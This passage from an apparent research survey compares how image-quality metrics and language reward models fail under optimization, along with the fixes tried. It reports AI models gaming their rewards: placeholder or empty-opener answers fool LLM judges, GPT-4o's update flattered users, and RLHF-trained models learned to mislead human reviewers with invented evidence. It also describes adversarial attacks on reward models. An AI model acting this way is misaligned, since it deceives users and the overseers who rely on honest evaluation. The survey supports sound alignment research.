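| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
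| UnifiedReward (vision-language model) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA (quality metric) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA (quality metric) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing here. For one pair, the prompt described a handbag to the left of a toaster, and HPS scored the clean picture 0.227 and the one with artifacts 0.290.

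Grounding DINO has a similar overall accuracy for a different reason. It tied on 143 pairs, but when it scored one picture higher, it was right 78% of the time. Its main weakness is that most malformations don't change its score. MANIQA gave the picture with artifacts the higher score in 60% of pairs, so training on it could encourage artifacts. They may come with sharper detail or stronger colours that raise MANIQA's score, though Hong and colleagues didn't test this. MANIQA is also one of the six metrics in the perceptual score of the NTIRE 2026 super-resolution contest.

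The researchers selected the pairs, so the percentages may not apply to generated pictures in general. They also didn't train a generator on ImageReward, the most accurate of the existing judges they tested, and it might lose its advantage once a generator optimized against it.

### Adding a penalty for artifacts

Hong and colleagues then built a judge for this particular fault. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

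$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the picture scores 0.75. The vision-language model needed no further training. A program repeatedly rewrote the question and kept the wordings that best separated about 200 labelled pictures. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

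The new judge was correct on 161 of the 202 pairs (80%) and tied on 2. The paper describes no separate test set, so the accuracy on new pictures may be lower. The researchers added the judge's score to the existing rewards and repeated the training. GPT-4o then rated the pictures on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge.

| Janus-Pro version and reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
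|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, untrained on any reward | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Smaller, HPS and artifact penalty | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Smaller, Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Smaller, Grounding DINO and artifact penalty | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 |
| Larger, untrained on any reward | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
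| Larger, HPS and artifact penalty | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The penalty raised realism in every case. When combined with HPS, it lowered aesthetic quality from 0.612 to 0.547 in the smaller version and from 0.653 to 0.582 in the larger one. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colours. If GPT-4o also overrates strong colour, viewers may not see all of that drop as a loss in quality. When combined with Grounding DINO, which had made the scenes plainer, the penalty raised aesthetic quality.

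According to GPT-4o, training on HPS alone improved the smaller version in all three respects, despite the saturation and artifacts. The same training lowered realism and consistency in the larger version, which started from a much higher level. An imperfect reward may still help a weak generator that has many obvious faults, and do more harm to a strong one.

### Combining several rewards

Two studies from 2026 went further in combining rewards. Ba and colleagues argue that training every picture towards the same maximum score is part of the problem. The score a good picture can reach varies by prompt, so on some prompts a generator may only be able to approach the maximum by exploiting the judge.

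One method generates 50 pictures per prompt in advance and keeps those that no other picture beats on every score. Training then moves the other pictures' scores towards those of the pictures it kept. GPT-4o checks for signs of collapse, and the program drops a judge that seems to be causing it. Even with these precautions, only 17% of the pictures improved on all four judges' scores. When HPS was the only judge used in training, the new picture scored higher than the untrained model's on HPS for 88% of prompts, but on CLIP for only 37%.

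The largest project comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people choose between pictures from two unnamed models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a preference scorer on about 5 million of these votes. They combined it with a checklist for each prompt, averaging 18 questions, which a vision-language model answers about the picture.

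The checklist introduced its own distortion by encouraging the generator to add unrequested objects. When a prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained on the preference score and the checklist also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Such an object makes it easier for the judge to answer "yes". Ban and colleagues therefore added questions about unrequested content, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence. When they applied these questions to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail.

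They then examined 205 of the resulting model's failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled text to pictures that needed none, and it made pictures photorealistic when the prompt had asked for an illustration. The second fault is hard to detect by looking at a picture on its own, so they had a vision-language model compare each picture with the untrained generator's version.

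Instead of rewarding pictures for passing these checks, they used the checks as a veto:

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

Here z is the normalized preference score, and v is 1 if a check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. If a picture has garbled text, a preference score of 1.5 becomes a reward of 0, while a score of −0.5 stays as it is. Passing a check adds nothing to the reward, so there is less incentive to exploit the check. Gemini, Google's multimodal model, chose the trained generator's pictures over the untrained one's in 63% of comparisons when training used the veto, and in 53% when it used an ordinary reward for passing the checks.

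### How much of this people have confirmed

The Arena project has the strongest evidence of human preference because its trained models competed on the public leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev, a large open generator, rose from 1,133 to 1,202 Elo points. With that 69-point lead, people should prefer the trained version about 60% of the time. Earlier estimates from automatic judges ranged from 57% to 66%, depending on the judge and the preference scorer used in training. A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose by about 20 points, equivalent to a 53% preference rate, but the margin of error on its new score was 13 points.

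The preference scorer learned from votes on the same leaderboard used for this test, which limits the test's value as a held-out judge. If Arena's voters put too much weight on striking colours at a quick glance, both the reward and the test would share that bias. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) used a more informative design, in which ten trained annotators and three experts rated realism and aesthetic quality separately from their overall preference.

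Ban and colleagues also report that training on a preference score alone makes images look better but follow the prompt less closely, though they tested those generators only with automatic judges. For FLUX.2-dev, the judges disagreed. The generator trained only on Arena's scorer beat the untrained one in 51% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 42% of those judged by GPT-5.4. The one trained only on PickScore beat it in 46% and 52%, respectively. For Ideogram 4, the judges agreed that training on either score alone made the pictures worse.

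Ba and colleagues had ten people compare pictures for 300 prompts. Viewers preferred the new method's pictures to the untrained model's 76% of the time and to those of a model trained only on HPS 74% of the time. Nobody compared the HPS-trained and untrained models directly, but the similar percentages suggest that viewers saw little difference in quality between them, despite the large gain in HPS. A model trained on a weighted sum of four scores did no better, losing 80% of its comparisons with the new method.

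The strongest single-score model in this test used HP, a scorer that had predicted human choices with 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPS. The new method beat that model only 61% of the time. The more accurate scorer also seems to have been the better one to optimize for here, unlike in some of the image-metric experiments.

Picture quality depends on the training algorithm as well as the judge. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers trained the same generator on PickScore with three algorithms, one of them new. Eight people who didn't know which algorithm had been used for each picture chose the new algorithm's pictures 51% of the time, and those of the other two 29% and 19%. The untrained generator was not among the options, so the test doesn't show whether any of the training helped.

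In Hong and colleagues' study, people labelled the pairs of pictures, but automatic judges measured the results of training. Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because HPS, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP. This shared base may be why training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that a model trained on HPS's choices did unusually well on other public scorers. The researchers suspect that the scorers share biases.

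Large vision-language models may be more dependable at detecting obvious failures. Ba and colleagues asked human experts to examine 200 samples for signs of reward hacking, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 90.5%. This supports using GPT-4o to stop a training run that is collapsing. It is weaker evidence for trusting GPT-4o's ratings of realism and beauty in pictures that have not collapsed, and much of the case for the artifact penalty depends on those ratings.

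## Reward models for language: which lessons carry over

Machine translation is the closest parallel in text to the work on image metrics. A translation metric usually compares a system's output with a human translation, much as a full-reference metric compares a picture with its original. Researchers validate the translation metric by checking how well its scores correlate with human ratings. Reward models for chatbots usually have no such reference, so it is harder to tell when they are wrong.

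### A translation metric that undervalues numbers

COMET is a neural network that reads a source sentence, a translation and a human reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. Its scores match human ratings better than those of older metrics such as BLEU and chrF++, which count the words or letter sequences that a translation shares with the reference. To look for its weaknesses, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used COMET to choose between translations. Their system produced 100 candidates for each sentence, and a program selected the one with the highest average score when the candidates took turns as the reference:

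$$y^*=\arg\max_{h\in C}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

Here x is the source sentence, C is the set of candidates, and u is the metric. This procedure, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, is a mild form of optimization because it can only pick from sentences the system already produces.

Selecting translations by their COMET scores exposed a serious fault in the metric, which can favor translations with wrong numbers. One source sentence gave 1970 as the year a musician called Green left a band, but the translation selected by COMET gave 1980. Across about 2,000 German and English sentences, selecting by BLEU or chrF++ produced number error rates of 4.4% and 4.6%, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for the 2021 version. Selecting by COMET also led to more errors in people's names.

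Amrhein and Sennrich then made small changes to correct translations and measured how far the COMET score fell. Changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered the score more than ten times as much as changing one digit of a number, although readers can usually work out the intended word from a misspelling but not the correct date from a wrong one. In an earlier test, COMET had usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But this blind spot matters when candidates differ in many ways at once, as real ones do, because a slight improvement in wording can outweigh the tiny penalty for a wrong number.

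Retraining COMET on about 61,000 extra examples with altered numbers and names helped only partly. The retrained version still selected more wrong numbers than BLEU did. The researchers suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers very similarly, which would be hard to undo with more ratings.

### Checking one metric with another

Translation researchers often select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this precaution works. They selected from 128 candidates per sentence and averaged the results over 14 language pairs. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are neural metrics, while chrF and BLEU measure text overlap.

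| How the program chose the translation | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| Best by MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| Best by XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 | 18.5 |

Each neural metric scored the other's selections above the ordinary output, while the overlap metrics scored them well below it. Human raters then marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. By their ratings, translations selected with a single metric were no better than the ordinary output, even though both neural metrics had scored them higher. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics may give high scores to fluent but inaccurate translations. DISTS similarly failed to expose the preprocessor trained on LPIPS.

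Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, compared individual sentences and found that the distortion came from a minority of them. When COMET was used to select English-to-Chinese translations, about a third of the sentences shifted towards higher COMET and lower chrF scores. On around 63%, the two scores still moved in the same direction. They found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

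Optimizing less heavily against the metrics did less harm. When Pombal and colleagues used metrics only to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million, most metrics of both kinds scored the resulting system above one trained on a random sample. A metric can therefore be good enough for filtering data but still mislead when used to pick the final output.

The tests used to rank metrics are also biased. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the standard tests of translation metrics favour adequacy (keeping the meaning) over fluency, so metrics that do the same rank higher. Developers who follow those rankings build the bias into their metrics, much as image researchers may have fitted theirs to a few old collections.

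### The over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how far optimization can go before a reward model's score misleads. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a language model against each one while tracking the gold-standard model's score.

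They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model answers exactly as it did before optimization and grows as the model gives more answers that used to be rare.

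On the first curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so 1,000 samples give a distance of 2.4 and 60,000 give only 3.2. The researchers chose the formula using results up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the results at 60,000 well.

Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score that optimization could reach, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping optimization early.

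The gold standard is itself a reward model, so flaws it cannot detect never lower the gold score. These curves show how far a small judge departs from a larger one of the same kind, and its departure from human opinion could be greater.

### Later curves

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. It used GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality and found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline in quality.

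The same problem occurs when a judge scores answers against a checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical model trained on such scores. Its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

True quality can fall without rising first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning experiment, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, even as the reward improved. In a larger test after training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that how true quality changes during optimization depends on which outputs the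 judge's errors favour. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which the 2022 study had not reduced to a formula. They proved that

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where Δ is the gain in true reward, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. With p set to 1 for simplicity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. A developer who lets K grow faster than the logarithm of the data gains nothing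 in this model and risks over-optimization.

The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the "true" reward again came from a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

### Style that earns too much credit

Many known faults of reward models involve rewarding some property of an answer too much. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models with the majority choice of three people. The automatic judges disagreed with people on 39.4% of the pairs of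 answers.

The gap between the models' choices and people's varied by feature. The reward models chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time. People liked the lists too, and disagreed with the reward models on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time. The general-purpose models chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

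The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of the data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, a very slight preference. The reward models seem to have learned strong rules from weak patterns like this. Image preference scorers may have done the same with saturated colour.

Attempts to remove a bias can reverse it. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics questions with short and long versions of the correct answer. An older model gave too much credit to long answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to prevent that, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

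All five models also over-rewarded confidence. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they usually scored the confident one higher.

To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

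| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led a major public leaderboard for reward models at the time, yet it dropped the right answer in almost a third of the cases where the user was wrong. A simple correction that worked for length and confidence failed here because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

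These properties are also connected. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the length penalty caused neither the overconfidence nor the drop in accuracy. With length no longer rewarded, training apparently relied more on the reward for sounding sure.

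### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early explanation of why an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not publish an experiment that isolates the new reward, so how much it contributed is uncertain. If the explanation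 is right, both the training and the users giving the ratings over-rewarded agreement.

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the test results are good.

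### Factual truth as a blind spot

Reward models can recognize many false statements, but they are worse at detecting the errors that language models make unprompted. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models on both these errors and subtle ones that a model was told to insert, and the unprompted errors were harder to detect. A test built from planted errors would therefore overstate how well a reward model catches false statements.

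*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that several rewards designed for factuality credited length, format or brevity instead. FactGRPO's reward adds points for true claims but gives too little weight to relevance, so a model can raise its score by adding true statements that don't answer the question. FLAME's reward scored the original model's answers above those of the model FLAME had trained.

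In the omitted-attribute model, accuracy falls when it competes for a limited budget with something the reward measures. Leaving accuracy out of the reward doesn't by itself make it fall. The legal model's loss of 43 percentage points shows how large the drop can be, but the experiment doesn't establish whether such competition caused it.

### Faults that fit none of the three types

Reward models also react to differences that people don't care about, which is the opposite of a blind spot. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the questions and answers in a popular benchmark without changing which answer was better. One ordinary reward model's accuracy on chat questions fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 points. This closely parallels how invisible changes to images shifted their no-reference quality scores.

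In one of their results, a reward model does seem to over-reward a property, in this case formatting. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution displayed its result in a box, while every wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy may have come from favouring the box.

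Some language-model judges accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model began to write only openers such as "Solution". The judge compared each response with a correct reference answer, yet still marked these openers as correct. On one set of questions, the words "Thought process:" alone passed 67% of the time with Qwen2.5-72B, 73% with LLaMA3-70B and 29% with GPT-4o, but only 3.4% with GPT-o1 and 0.5% with Claude 4.

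The empty opener is like the enormous first sample that broke PESQ, a strange input that makes the scoring procedure fail. Language-model judges can often tell ordinary right answers from wrong ones, so it would be a stretch to call this failure a blind spot for correctness.

In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model being trained to propose scientific ideas learned to write placeholders such as "your answer here". The judge, which had access to the real paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds of training and then climbed to almost 1. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses with perfect scores. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse into placeholders in less than one pass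 through the training data. The image metrics described so far could not fail this way because they do not generate text.

Averaging failure has no clear counterpart in these studies. The nearest is vagueness, which Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest may escape criticism because a vague statement is hard to prove wrong. But a judge that acted like squared error would favour cautious answers when the truth is uncertain, and the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized caution. Text also has fewer halfway points than pixels. Grey lies between black and white, but if a band member left in either 1970 or 1980, 1975 is certainly wrong.

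### Where the parallel breaks down

A codec developer can compare a compressed picture with the original. An open-ended request has no known perfect answer that could set a reward model's scale. Developers can limit how far a language model moves from its starting point, but this only keeps it close to its old answers, which may be wrong. Mathematics and translation often do have reference answers, though a judge can still use them badly, as the empty openers show.

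Errors are also harder to notice in text than in images. Ringing, checkerboard patterns and oversaturated colours are visible at a glance, while a false claim can read exactly like a true one, and a flaw in a long program may appear only with unusual input. Images can also contain errors that viewers miss, such as false detail in enhanced photographs, but hidden errors are a central concern in text.

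In language tasks, how an answer was reached can also matter. Viewers have no reason to care how an encoder produced a good picture, but a proof needs valid steps as well as the right last line. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined correct answers from a model trained only on whether its final answer was right, and identified six recurring kinds of flawed reasoning behind them. In one kind, the solution jumps to the right result without any logic that the human reviewers could follow. A judge that receives only the final answer cannot penalize these flaws, just as VMAF v0 cannot penalize damage to colours it never receives.

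The most serious difference is that a panel can be wrong about whether an answer is correct, whereas a picture that a panel says looks good does look good for most purposes. Training can make such mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. People had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong outputs.

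| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. On the passage questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that people wrote to check them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models improved, and their errors misled people far less often. The imperfect rewards were therefore the likely cause.

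The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers worked under time limits. Reviewers with more time would presumably accept fewer errors. But Wen and colleagues point out that the same answers can also mislead developers, so the usual spot check of a few examples may not reveal the problem.

### Whether the analogy misleads

A sceptic could argue that research on image and video metrics is a poor guide to reward models for language. Its most dependable remedy is to ask a panel of viewers, but a developer who does the same with text may end up trusting human approval that training has inflated. Another good safeguard, a small weight on squared error, requires an original to compare against, which a language model's answer usually lacks. The particular faults of SSIM or VMAF are also little help in predicting those of a reward model that can follow an argument and be retrained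 on new answers.

This argues strongly against borrowing the remedies, but less strongly against expecting the same kind of failure. COMET is reference-based, correlated well with human ratings and chose from only 100 candidates, yet it selected translations with wrong numbers. Anyone could confirm those errors by checking the source sentence, so they don't depend on a panel's taste.

The image research also includes scanners that replaced one digit with another, an error that resembles a fluent falsehood. Such errors are a better guide to a reward model's hidden faults than blur or ringing, which anyone can see, but they don't indicate how common hidden faults are in language models.

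## Attempts to repair a judge and how well they worked

A developer with a misleading judge can change the judge or limit how much they optimize against it. Netflix's cap on contrast gain in VMAF and the artifact penalty for image generators each targeted one known fault. More general remedies can be applied without knowing the fault in advance, but most of the evidence for them comes from automated substitutes for human raters.

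### Retraining on pictures that expose the judge

Retraining mainly helps with properties the judge over-rewards, because it adds ratings of outputs beyond the range of the original data. It can remove a blind spot only if the judge's internal features still differ between the good output and the bad one.

Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, tried this on a small no-reference network. They made 100,000 distorted pictures from 10,000 photographs and ran a maximum-differentiation competition between the network and nine full-reference metrics. After fifteen people rated the selected pictures, Wang and Ma retrained the network on those ratings and the old data. They then searched again, so each column below covers new pictures chosen to expose the current version's errors.

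| Rank correlation with human ratings | Before retraining | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 0.633 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Best of the nine full-reference metrics | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| SSIM | 0.615 | 0.482 | 0.499 |

One round moved the network from near the bottom of the ranking to first place, even though it had no access to the originals. The other metrics' scores fell partly because a better network exposes more of their errors. Before the first round, the network gave a severely darkened picture 76 out of 100. Its score for a similar picture that was not in the first batch fell from 57 to 36 after that round. The second round brought no clear gain, and Wang and Ma suspected overfitting.

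The search covered only 25 familiar kinds of distortion, and nobody then trained an image enhancer against the repaired network. The network may still give high scores to patterns outside those 25 kinds.

Full-reference opponents also don't work for ordinary snapshots, because there are no originals to compare them against. *Troubleshooting Blind Image Quality Models in the Wild* (2021) instead compared a network with 120 ensembles of pruned copies of itself, which had some connections removed. Each round of retraining took about 162 hours on one graphics card. Pruned copies probably share many of the original's blind spots, so this search may miss those.

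### Repeated rounds of preference collection

A reward model first learns from the starting language model's answers, few of which are very good. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model's scores can therefore become unreliable as the answers improve. Developers respond by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's answers, retraining the reward model and training the language model again, which is slow and expensive.

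Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to measure the language model's true score. In the first round, that score fell below zero once the language model's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

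The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the language model from its original version each time. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's over-optimized model, its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A developer who notices over-optimization late may therefore have to go back to an earlier version of the model.

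Real raters can be wrong, unlike the simulated rater, whose judgments were correct by definition. If training has made wrong answers more persuasive, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, a new round of human comparisons could train the reward model to prefer those answers.

### Training a model to find the failures

Ordinary optimization finds a reward model's faults slowly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that the targeted reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored very low. Four people checked 50 pairs of answers for each attack method. An attack counted as successful if the targeted reward model preferred the answer that people considered worse.

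| Targeted reward model | Success of the dedicated search | Success of ordinary over-optimization | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | High scores despite gibberish in a long answer |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | High scores for answers without punctuation |

In a separate experiment with smaller reward models, the researchers added about 1,000 such answers to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer. After two rounds, the search for such answers no longer worked. A language model trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although in simulations its best result was only slightly better. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models,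 rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the score barely reflected the greater stability.

This search depends on the two reward models disagreeing. If both overrate the same bad answer, the search has no reason to produce it.

Protecting a judge against one kind of failure may not protect it against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether edits could make a rejected answer score higher than the preferred one, and whether inserting an unrelated sentence could raise a good answer's score.

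| Extra training for the reward model | Edits that succeeded | Insertions that raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 2.33% |
| On simple edits | 67.0% | 1.79% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 0.03% |

Training the judge on edits did little to protect it against inserted sentences, but training it on insertions helped somewhat against edits. So many edit attempts still succeeded because the test allowed up to 512 rounds of changes.

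Tamber and colleagues then trained language models on the ordinary and combined versions of the reward model. An AI judge preferred the models trained on the combined version in about 46% of comparisons and the others in 39% to 43%; the rest were ties. The gain is small, and no people took part in the comparisons. A more heavily hardened reward model fitted held-out preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one, but language models trained on it did just as well as those trained on the milder version. Anyone selecting reward models by validation results alone would have rejected it.

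### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several judges, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of the average of k judges then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five judges with independent errors reduces the typical error by 55%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five judges reduces it by only 8%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 11%. An ensemble can therefore help when one member over-rewards a property by accident, but not when all the members share a blind spot, such as a bias towards blurred guesses.

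*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) are early tests of reward model ensembles. According to Bukharin and colleagues' summary of this line of work, ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

Newer results are mixed. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked better, and came close to pooling all the comparisons.

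Some developers subtract points when the judges in an ensemble disagree, on the theory that disagreement signals an unfamiliar answer. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with it among the answers from their search (−0.70). Disagreement is a good way to find failures, but penalizing it throughout training would mostly add noise.

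### Penalties for drifting and early stopping

Developers can also leave the judge alone and restrict the optimizer. In language-model training, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, π₀ is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the current model's answers, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. The model that maximizes the penalized reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

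$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a true answer 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. The table shows how often the fully optimized model gives the false answer.

| Penalty strength β | Judge overrates the false answer by 1 point | Judge scores both answers equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 10% |

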